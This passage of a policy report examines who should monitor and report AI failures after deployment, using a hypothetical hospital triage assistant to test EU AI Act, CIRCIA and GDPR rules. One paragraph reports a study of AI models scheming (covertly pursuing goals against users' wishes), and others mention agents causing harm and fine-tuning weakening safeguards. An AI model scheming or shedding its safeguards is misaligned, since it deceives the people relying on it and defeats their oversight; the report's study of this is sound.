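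The 38.3% figure is weaker support for downstream duties than it first appears. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, and the paper does not separate them. Of the AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, so their monitoring was immature and may have improved since. Among the severe incidents studied in depth, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% involved failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad outputs or faulty content filters. The data also come from one company's incident system. If a hospital never connected a missed heart attack with the AI model, the case would not appear in either group.

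### What news reports reveal about monitoring

If firms do not pass on what they know, the state might still learn of failures from the press. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tested how much press reports reveal by checking incidents against nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST.

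The study started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480. An automated analysis then searched the reports and database fields for signs that a firm had done what each provision describes. Each incident could count as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

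| Duty or practice | Signs the study looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | How the incident came to light; words about monitoring | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| Reporting serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | Severity; evidence of a report | No evidence in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| Ongoing monitoring (NIST) | Evidence of monitoring | Present in 9.4% |
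| Response to risks (NIST) | Words about repair or correction | Absent in 92.7% |
| Communication (NIST) | Words about disclosure | Absent in 90.6% |
| Withdrawal of the system (NIST) | Words about recall, suspension or shutdown | Present in 57.5% |
| Accountability (NIST) | Words about responsibility or investigation | Absent in 91.5% |
| Safeguards for automated decisions, and breach notices (GDPR) | Words about human oversight, explanation or notification | Insufficient evidence in 92.2% of 219 applicable incidents |

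These percentages measure what journalists and other public sources mentioned. A company that monitored its product carefully and informed a regulator in confidence would look the same as one that did nothing. Withdrawal probably scores highest because customers and reporters notice when a product disappears but rarely see a monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues say they are not making legal judgments, and they would have had little basis for them because Articles 72 and 73 did not yet apply when the study appeared in May 2026.

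Some of the study's labels overstate what its method can show. For example, the study searched for words about repair and presented their absence as the lack of an incident response plan. It also reports that 99.6% of incidents show no evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but its coding table doesn't include that provision.

In its most prominent result, the study rated 87.5% of the 24 incidents that firms detected through internal monitoring as at least partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. Much of this gap may come from the method, which used how an incident was detected as one of the signs of monitoring. The finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents has a similar weakness, because faults that firms find and fix quietly seldom reach a news-based database.

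Mumtaz and colleagues compare risk categories, sectors and countries, but they do not compare developers with deployers. Their results therefore cannot show whether a developer or a hospital held the missing monitoring records, or whether the records never existed. The results do show that a government relying on the press would learn very little about how firms monitor their systems.

### Why raw counts mislead

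Incident counts are also hard to interpret, because a count can rise when people report a larger share of failures, when more people use AI, or when each use becomes more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) identifies four problems with raw counts and proposes a remedy for each. The last column applies these remedies to the triage assistant.

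| Problem | Remedy | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts use inconsistent categories | Define who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period | Among chest-pain patients the assistant rated, how many heart attacks did it call routine each quarter? |
| Wider use looks like greater danger | Estimate harm and exposure separately | Count all chest-pain ratings as well as the missed heart attacks |
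| Missing data looks like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, and give no answer if it is too weak | Give no figure if hospitals do not follow patients after discharge |
| Totals depend on reporting habits | Compare trends, because a stable bias largely cancels out | Compare the same hospitals a year apart |

The fourth remedy works only while reporting habits stay the same, and a new legal duty to report would change them. In the duty's first year, the number of reports would probably jump even if the systems had become safer.

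Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 described individual cases, and the others were safety tests or reports about wider patterns. The researchers estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

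The researchers based this estimate largely on figures from OpenAI, which reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, and that the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third, although the number that went badly still grew. Their model assigned a weight of 58.6% to this reading, in which exposure rises while harm per conversation falls, and 31.6% to the data being too uncertain to classify.

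The estimate of 4 million is very rough. It applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI measured bad answers on conversations it had chosen as "challenging", so the rate is probably too high for ordinary conversations. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 conversations, compared with 12 database entries.

In this case the developer had the best data, which counts against the premise for downstream duties. But OpenAI was also the deployer, and the harmful event was a reply its own systems produced. If a counselling service built its product on the same model, the service would have the case notes and follow-up calls, while OpenAI would have at most the transcripts.

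### Who answers for recorded incidents

New duties would be less necessary if the firms that knew most about a failure disclosed it voluntarily. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked for public responses to 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged responses in 48 of them, but most were comments from victims or legislators, or statements that journalists and regulators had requested. Only five reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. One came from Microsoft after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, and another from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a toddler.

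The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Having one identifiable responsible company therefore did not make a response more likely. Richards and colleagues found no responses where a third party had deployed another company's large language model, as with the triage assistant.

When two firms are involved, each can blame the other. In one case, a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The hospital's configuration records, unlike a news archive, could show whether tailoring contributed to the errors.

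These results also depend on who counts as a deployer. Richards and colleagues used the database's own labels. Allmendinger and colleagues rejected those labels and used the EU definitions instead. Under their coding rules, a journalist who tests a system already on the market is its deployer, and a company that runs its own test before release is both provider and deployer. Also, a firm that said nothing publicly may still have told its customers or regulators.

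McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written account of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit. The companies that best understand a failure are therefore often the most reluctant to document it. Many instead collect complaints, bug reports and descriptions of model flaws. These records can serve some of the same purposes as incident reports, but a search for "AI incidents" would miss them.

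### Few harms or poor records?

The strongest doubt about extending duties downstream comes from Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), who take the risk seriously. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, they describe verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models as "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it may be hard to prove a modification caused the harm, and that the media tend to report misuse of an AI system without asking which model it used or whether anyone had modified it. For example, they think it plausible that some deepfake pornography came from modified image models, but they could not confirm it.

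The scarcity of clear cases is still some evidence that such harms are rare. Williams and colleagues report that more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by late 2023, and that one public library hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If modifications often caused deaths, we would expect lawsuits or official investigations to have revealed a few such cases.

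That argument is much weaker for harms that build up slowly. According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. They are unlikely to record harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes outside the English-speaking world. The lender may replace the system before anyone recognises the pattern.

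Newer collections contain more cases but do not settle the question. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched over 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Searching shared transcripts evidently reveals many failures, but people choose which transcripts to post, so the sample may not be representative.

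*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools. A generative system acted in 336 of these events, and actual harm occurred in 81 of those (24%). Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% reflects which events they collected, not how risky agents are in use, because the catalogue includes research demonstrations and privately discovered weaknesses.

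A random audit would be the most direct way to tell whether harm is rare or just poorly recorded. A reviewer could check 1,000 randomly chosen triage ratings that drew no complaint against what later happened to each patient. If none was dangerous, the true rate among such ratings is probably below 0.3%. If 20 were dangerous, the complaints file has been missing many dangerous ratings.

Another method, capture-recapture, estimates missing cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists. If staff complaints identify 40 dangerous ratings, a separate chart review identifies 50, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 10, or 200. The two lists together contain 80, so 120 would be missing from both. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash records, notes that the method assumes the lists are independent and every case is equally easy to find. If the same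 dramatic cases tend to reach both lists, the estimate will be too low. The gaps can be large even where reporting is well established. A French study that linked records of 59,714 road casualties found that the police had recorded only 37.7% of them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so changes in detection effort can also help show whether harm is rare or poorly recorded. If a hospital doubles its chart reviews and finds twice as many dangerous ratings, its earlier records were probably poor. If it finds no more than before, the harm is more likely to be rare.

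These methods can estimate how often harm occurs, but not whether a modification caused it. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running and how the builder had changed it, then run the failed case many times on both the original and the modified model. When nobody knows which model produced a harmful image or text, patterns embedded in the output could help identify it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such techniques but says they need further research before they can become a standard part of monitoring.

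A regulator could carry out the audits at a few dozen hospitals before deciding whether every deployer should report. The hospitals would have to supply patient outcomes, the software firm its version history, and the host a count of requests.

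## When should a firm that modifies a model take on its developer's duties?

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as the triage assistant, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Under both sets of rules, a firm that changes the AI it uses can become its provider, but the tests differ. The test for systems depends on the name on the product, its design and its purpose, while the test for models depends mainly on how much computing power the change took. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also distinguishes firms that fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller dataset) from firms that integrate a model into a product. The software firm behind the triage assistant may do both, so both tests matter to it.

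### How a firm becomes the provider of a system

Article 25 can turn a distributor, an importer, a deployer or any other third party into the provider of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, gives three ways this can happen:

- The firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
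- The firm makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- The firm changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital did any of these things to the triage assistant or to another AI system, it would have to monitor that system under a written plan and, as its provider, report and investigate serious incidents. The original provider would stop being the provider of that system but would still have to help the hospital. The Digital Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. It is unclear whether the original provider must also tell the hospital about failures it later discovers at other hospitals.

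The original provider may not learn of a modification either. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), finds no direct duty on a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider. If the hospital substantially altered the triage assistant but thought it had only changed a setting, it would notify the software firm after the man's cardiac arrest and wait for that firm to report. The software firm could reply that it is no longer the provider, and much of the 15-day limit might pass before the two agreed on who had to report.

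### Which modifications are substantial

A modification is substantial only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The modification must also affect compliance with those requirements or change the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance are not substantial.

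The original provider therefore has some control over its customers' legal position. A hospital can extend the assistant to its children's ward without becoming a provider if the software firm's assessment covers both adults and children, but it might become one if the assessment covers only adults. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the cost of later reassessment.

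CERRE works through several changes to a system that ranks job applicants. The table applies its reasoning to the triage assistant.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The hospital adds a feature that analyses video of patients in the waiting room | Substantial, unless the original assessment foresaw it |
| The hospital extends the assistant to a wider group of patients | Unclear, because the listed use stays the same |
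| The hospital lowers the score needed for an urgent rating, using the settings menu | Unclear, because the risk changes although the code and training data do not |
| The hospital retrains the assistant each year on its latest records | Routine if the assessment foresaw it; otherwise unclear |
| The software firm replaces the foundation model | The firm remains the provider, but may need a new assessment if the change was unplanned |

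A change can also make a neighbouring system more dangerous. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise an alarm if they deteriorate on the ward. The alarm system uses the risk score to set its thresholds. When the first vendor recalibrates the score under a plan it declared in advance, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, so nobody's role changes.

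CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that firms are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and they would probably benefit from leaving routine updates out. But the paper also suggests a safeguard that would add to their work, which is to check periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

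### A new purpose without a technical change

If a hospital licenses a general chatbot, writes a prompt that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and puts the tool into use, it has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. This is because it has given the chatbot a new purpose, which is what matters legally, even though it has not trained anything. CERRE reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a general system to shortlist job applicants.

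Informal use is harder to classify. A nurse might ask the hospital's general assistant to summarise a patient's notes, or might ask which of two patients to see first. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, describes draft Commission guidance from May 2026. Under the draft, pointing a person to relevant data can count as a preparatory task, but giving a specific recommendation cannot. Systems that perform only preparatory tasks may stay out of the high-risk category, so the summary might be exempt, but the advice on whom to see first would not. If one such request were enough to change a system's purpose, many deployers would become providers without realising it. CERRE warns against setting the threshold that low.

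The chatbot's provider can influence who has the high-risk duties through its own documents. According to Mayer Brown, a system's intended purpose under the draft depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not exclude high-risk uses, its purpose includes those uses, and the provider itself has the high-risk duties. The provider can avoid this by clearly forbidding customers to turn its system into a high-risk one. Under Article 25, that prohibition also means it does not have to cooperate with a customer that does so anyway.

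A sentence in the terms of use could thus leave the hospital with a provider's duties but without the documentation it needs to carry them out. Article 25 also requires a written agreement with suppliers, which might fill this gap, and the amended text names AI models among the components the agreement covers. But CERRE considers it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use must still provide this help.

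An AI agent might also start doing high-risk work that no one chose for it. If a hospital lets an office agent manage appointments and the agent starts changing the order in which emergency patients are seen, no person has modified its purpose in the ordinary sense. CERRE thinks the changed-purpose rule suits such cases poorly.

The Omnibus left the three ways of becoming a provider unchanged. But Article 25 is in the same postponed part of the Act as Article 26, so it does not apply yet either. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

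### A third of the original computing power

The EU AI Act does not specify when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the firm becomes the provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

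A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24. If the software firm fine-tunes this model on 200,000 triage notes of about 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in all, it uses about 6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

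| Training or threshold | Operations | Tokens needed on this model |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 15 trillion |
| One-third threshold | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Fallback if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 79 billion |
| Fixed threshold in the 2025 consultation draft | 3 × 10^21 | About 7 billion |
| Fine-tuning on triage notes | 4.2 × 10^19 | 100 million |

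To reach the one-third threshold, the firm would need 10 billion notes of that length, which is more than one for every person alive.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing power on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat identical fine-tuning differently depending on the model's size. With a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out, and the threshold is a third of the original number of training tokens. The consultation draft had used a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Even that was about 70 times what the triage firm would use.

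The fallback threshold applies when a firm cannot be expected to know the original training compute and cannot estimate it. It is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 operations. In this example, the fallback is 63 times lower than the ordinary threshold, so a developer that keeps its training compute secret can subject its customers to a stricter threshold.

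The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. However much further training the developer does, the model remains the same model in law, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary. It can also be unclear who modified a model. If the software firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the developer usually keeps control of the weights. The European Commission treats this control as a potentially important factor in deciding which of them modified the model, so the software firm might not count as the modifier.

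A firm that crosses the threshold takes on duties limited to its modification. It must document what it changed, have a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. It has to report serious incidents under Article 55 only if the model has systemic risk. In the example, the original training and a modification at the threshold would total 8.4 × 10^24 operations, below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A firm slightly above the one-third threshold would therefore probably have no duty to report incidents as a model provider.

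If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The firm must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models, including incident reporting. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

The one-third rule had not changed by April 2026, when the European Commission's *General FAQ* still said that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of compute thresholds was among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the 10^25 figure, the fallback threshold for models with systemic risk would rise with it. The guidelines do not bind firms or courts, and the Court of Justice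 of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act.

### What the compute rule misses

The rule suits a firm that trains an existing model on trillions of additional tokens. Such a firm has effectively become a model developer, and the original developer's documentation will no longer describe its product well. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as firms use more computing power.

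Risk does not depend reliably on compute, though. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others, which looked at techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Small modifications can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the firm intending or noticing it.

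Some important changes use no training compute. The software firm could rewrite the system prompt, connect the assistant to a different record system or let it assign patients to a queue without a nurse's approval. Any of these could cause more harm than the fine-tuning, but each counts as zero under the rule.

The rule can also cover firms that add little danger. A company might cross the threshold by training a small model on trillions of words of ordinary Spanish, even if this only made the model better at Spanish. This mistake is fairly minor, because the company would mostly have to provide documentation.

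### A test based on safeguards and expected risk

Williams and colleagues offer a different way to decide which modifiers should have duties. It is a sketch for later use: they would begin with voluntary guidance and rules for upstream developers, and extend duties downstream if enough harm from modified models continued. A regulator would work through the following questions:

1. Do the regime's rules cover the original model? If they do not, the modifier has no duties.
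2. Did the firm intentionally or knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties. Regulators could make an exception if the upstream developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.
3. Does the firm have any other reason to believe that its modification could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, it has duties.

Regulators could give examples of what counts as a reason under the last question. Williams and colleagues suggest an explicit warning from the upstream developer, a large improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or a modification that used a substantial amount of compute. They suggest setting the compute level very high at first, such as 10% of the threshold that brings a foundation model into the regime. If that threshold were 10^25 operations, the level for modifications would be 10^24.

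The 10% figure would still be stricter than the Commission's rule for the largest models. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Commission's one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25, or 17 times as high as 10^24. However, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on triage notes would use only about 1/24,000 of 10^24 operations. That model would also be excluded at the first question if the regime covered only models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

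Firms with duties would have to register with an authority and describe the original model, their modifications and what they intend to do with the result. They would also have to show either that the modifications do not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that they have mitigated the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting where people can use the model.

Neither duty requires a firm to report what goes wrong afterwards. Williams and colleagues list incident reporting as a separate duty that a law could impose. In their example, a modifier monitors and records safety incidents and reports them to the upstream developer. Registration would still make these reports more useful, because an investigator could find every registered product based on the same model.

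### Four ways to choose which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues say that a criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too inclusive, but no criterion does well on all four.

| Criterion | Good proxy for risk? | Easy to measure? | Difficult to game? | Avoids covering too many firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Weak, because small changes can be dangerous | Fairly, if the original figure is available | No, because a firm can stop just below the threshold | Yes, at current levels |
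| Knowingly altered safeguards | Good for misuse, weak for ordinary errors | Partly; it requires evidence of what the firm knew | Partly; a firm can avoid finding out | Mostly |
| Changed purpose | Good for harm in everyday use | Yes for a dedicated product, no for a general assistant | Partly; terms of use can shift the duties | Only if occasional informal use does not count |
| Safety case no longer holds | Potentially the best | No; it requires tests after the change | Depends on how precise the case is | Yes, if the case is precise |

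A compute threshold gives the triage firm certainty but nothing else. The firm will have no duties as a model provider whether it fine-tunes on 100 million tokens or 10 billion, and whether or not its assistant is dangerous. The threshold could still be a useful backstop for the rare firm that retrains a model on an enormous scale.

A rule covering firms that knowingly alter safeguards would sometimes apply to the triage firm. Suppose the foundation model refuses to discuss dangerous drug doses, and the firm relaxes this restriction so that nurses can ask about overdoses. It has a good reason, but it has knowingly altered a safeguard. If the regime covered the model, the firm would have to register, and it could probably meet the other duty by limiting access to hospital staff. This seems a reasonable burden for a change that could be dangerous in a public chatbot.

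Fine-tuning might also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. If a firm has duties only when it knows about the added risk or has other reasons to expect it, a firm with no cause for suspicion could avoid those duties by not testing its safeguards. A law that used this criterion would therefore need to require a basic test of safeguards after fine-tuning.

Of the four criteria, only changed purpose clearly covers the fault in the chest-pain case. The model's safeguards may have worked, and the firm may have done no fine-tuning, but it sold a general model as a tool for deciding which patients could wait. A regulator can establish this from the product's instructions before anyone is hurt. But a rule based on purpose alone would not cover the firm later relaxing the restriction on drug doses, because the purpose would stay the same.

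Williams and colleagues use the term "safety case" to mean a developer's reasons and evidence for considering a system safe enough for a particular use. Under the last criterion, a modifier would have duties if the conditions behind the developer's safety case no longer held. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe partly because the model cannot act on outside records. The software firm would break that condition by letting the assistant write to patients' files. Aviation regulators similarly check how a modification affects an aircraft's original design.

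This criterion would follow risk more closely than the others, but the software firm would need to see the safety case and run tests before it knew whether it had duties. A developer's safety case might also focus on catastrophic misuse and omit heart attacks. The criterion is probably more useful for showing that a firm's modification is acceptable than for deciding which firms the law covers.

It is therefore better to give each duty its own trigger. There is good reason to make the software firm monitor and report patient harm if it changes the model's purpose, and to make it register and test the modified model if it knowingly weakens the safeguards. The firm does not need to take on all the model developer's duties in either case, since it cannot document training that it did not carry out.

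Williams and colleagues define a modifier broadly enough to include the software firm even if it only writes prompts and scaffolding. Their proposal does not cover firms that use a model unchanged, so a hospital that uses the finished assistant as supplied would have no duties, even though its records would show what happened to the man with chest pain.

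## Should duties depend on a firm's sector or on what its AI system can do?

A law could cover a hospital that uses an AI triage assistant without modifying it, either because it is a hospital or because of what the assistant does there. Existing sector rules use quite different criteria for whom they cover, and some already take into account what a system does.

### Lists of uses and lists of industries

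Annex III of the EU AI Act lists specific uses of AI in eight areas, such as education, employment and essential services, rather than covering everything that firms in those areas do. It includes a bank's system for scoring loan applicants but not its fraud detector. When deciding whether to add a use under Article 7, the European Commission must consider factors such as how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it, but it can add uses only within the eight existing areas. An agent that pays a shop's suppliers belongs to none of them, so covering it would take new legislation, even if such agents did a lot of damage.

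Article 73 of the AI Act has an exception for sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, so that firms don't have to report the same event twice. Latham & Watkins explain that, under the Commission's draft guidance, firms in those sectors would file AI Act reports only for violations of fundamental rights and report everything else under their sector's rules. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, lists these rules as DORA for financial services, NIS2 and CER for critical infrastructure, and MDR for medical devices.

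These regimes do not all cover the same events, though. MDR makes manufacturers report injuries involving their devices. NIS2 and DORA are mainly cybersecurity rules, covering events that compromise data, networks or digital services. Suppose NIS2 applies to the software firm behind the triage assistant because the firm also sells cloud services. The wrong rating for the man with chest pain compromised no network, so it would probably not count as an incident under NIS2. If the authorities still treated NIS2 as equivalent, the firm might not have to report his cardiac arrest to anyone. They could avoid this by checking whether the other regime covers the type of harm as well as the firm.

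The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, selects firms by industry. Covered firms will have to notify the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The law deals with cyberattacks and would not apply to a wrong triage rating, but its drafters also had to decide which firms should report incidents, and they explained their choices in detail.

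These duties have not yet taken effect. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026), so this one could last until the end of December. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. The final text is not yet public, so the details below come from the version that CISA (2024) proposed.

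CIRCIA applies only to entities in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but very few fall outside them. The health sector includes funeral homes, and the food sector includes about 935,000 restaurants and canteens. CISA counts roughly 35 million legal entities in the United States, most of them without employees, and believes the vast majority belong to at least one sector. Advertising agencies, law firms and think tanks are among the exceptions.

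The proposed rule would therefore cover an entity in one of the sectors only if the entity is too large to count as a small business in its industry, or if it meets a specific criterion, such as running a water system that serves more than 3,300 people. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks puts the total at about 316,000 entities. That is less than 1% of the 35 million, so the size test and the specific criteria exclude almost all of them. Some of CISA's reasoning is also based on function. It left out the smallest water systems partly because many of them, such as a hand-pumped well at a campsite, have no information systems to attack.

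CIRCIA also has an exception for firms that already report elsewhere, but it is stricter than the EU's. The other report must go to a federal agency, contain substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and be available to CISA under a sharing agreement. In its proposal, CISA did not identify any existing rule that meets this standard. Fein and colleagues report that at town halls in June 2026, firms asked for better alignment with health privacy and securities rules, but CISA did not commit to relaxing the standard. Firms may therefore have to file duplicate reports under CIRCIA, while the looser exception in the EU draft may leave some events unreported.

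### What sector tests do well

The best argument for a sector test is that firms can work out in advance whether they have duties. CISA expects banks, farms and water utilities to recognise their own sector easily. It rejected an alternative limited to critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Few private firms could judge whether their systems meet that definition, and CISA wanted a rule that different readers would interpret the same way. Pipeline owners don't have to make this judgement, because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tells each owner whether its pipeline is critical.

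Sector regulators also know what is normal in their sectors. CISA took the figure of 3,300 people from an existing water safety law after consulting the Environmental Protection Agency. A health regulator would know roughly how many heart attacks busy emergency departments miss without AI, so it could ask whether the triage assistant had increased that number, whereas a general AI authority would have to find out the number first.

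Existing reporting channels also save work. Most of the airports and aircraft operators that CIRCIA would cover already report cyber incidents to CISA under TSA rules, so the new duty would add little work for them.

But sector lists can go out of date. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, CISA relied on sector descriptions that often date from 2015 and were not written for regulatory purposes. The government was supposed to update them every four years but, by CISA's own account, had updated none by 2024. AI changes faster than dams or railways. The Commission proposed the first version of Annex III in 2021, before ordinary businesses could buy an agent that orders and pays for stock.

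Sector-based duties can miss the firm where a failure began. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a covered hospital must report an incident if an attack on its software supplier cuts off access to its records. The supplier must report only if the rule also covers it and it suffers a substantial incident of its own. A similar rule for AI failures would often leave out the firm best able to explain what happened.

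CISA did use a test based on effects to decide which incidents firms must report: an incident's actual impact determines whether it is reportable, even if it started in a system the firm considered unimportant. CISA argued that this saves firms from having to decide in advance which of their systems are critical. The same reasoning could apply to AI. A hospital can only guess beforehand how much harm an assistant might do, but after a cardiac arrest it can examine the patient's chart. A simple rule about which firms have duties could therefore work alongside a functional rule about which events they report. The functional rule would still need care, because several town-hall participants warned that CISA's impact criteria would overwhelm the agency with low-value reports.

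### The controller test in data protection law

Data protection law applies a functional test to almost the whole economy. Under the GDPR, a controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A bank and a florist with a mailing list are both controllers. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, calls controller and processor "functional concepts" because they allocate responsibility by what each party actually does.

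The guidelines distinguish between essential and non-essential means, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes guidelines on the GDPR concepts of controller, joint controller and processor*, so not every technical decision makes a supplier a controller. Essential means include whose data to use and how long to keep it. A processor can decide non-essential matters, such as which software to run. If the hospital decides that the triage assistant may use patients' histories and the software firm picks the database, the hospital is the controller and the firm is normally its processor. But if the firm also keeps the conversations to improve its own product, it is probably a controller for that use while remaining a processor for the rest.

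The CJEU's *Fashion ID* (2019) judgment limited a controller's duties. Fashion ID, a German online clothing retailer, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' personal data to Facebook Ireland as soon as they opened the site, even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. Fashion ID argued that it was not a controller, because it had no influence over which data the browser sent or what Facebook did with them.

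The court looked at each operation in the processing separately. It considered Fashion ID a joint controller, with Facebook, of the collection and transmission of the data. Without the button there would have been no transmission, and Fashion ID had added the button to gain publicity for its goods. But Fashion ID was not a controller of anything Facebook did with the data later. Its duties to inform visitors and, where the processing relied on consent, to obtain that consent therefore covered only collection and transmission. Those duties fell to Fashion ID because a visitor opening its website started the processing, and consent given only to Facebook would have come too late.

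The German court that referred the case worried about a much broader duty. Website operators cannot know everything that Facebook does with visitors' data, so requiring them to explain it all would in practice ban them from embedding other companies' content. Similarly, a law requiring the hospital to explain why a foundation model had rated chest pain as routine would in practice ban it from using the model.

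If lawmakers applied the same approach to safety data, each firm would be responsible for the operations it decides on. The hospital decides which patients the assistant rates and what nurses do with the ratings, so it would record overrides and report injuries. The software firm chooses the system prompt and scaffolding, so it would keep every version of both. Neither would be responsible for how the developer trained the model.

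The CJEU held that a firm can be a joint controller even if it has no access to the data. This makes sense for a notice to website visitors, which the retailer can write without seeing their data. But this part of the judgment does not carry over well to a duty to preserve logs, which only a firm that holds or can retrieve them can carry out. A functional law would therefore have to place the duty to preserve records on firms that possess them, and the duty to report on firms that control how the system is used.

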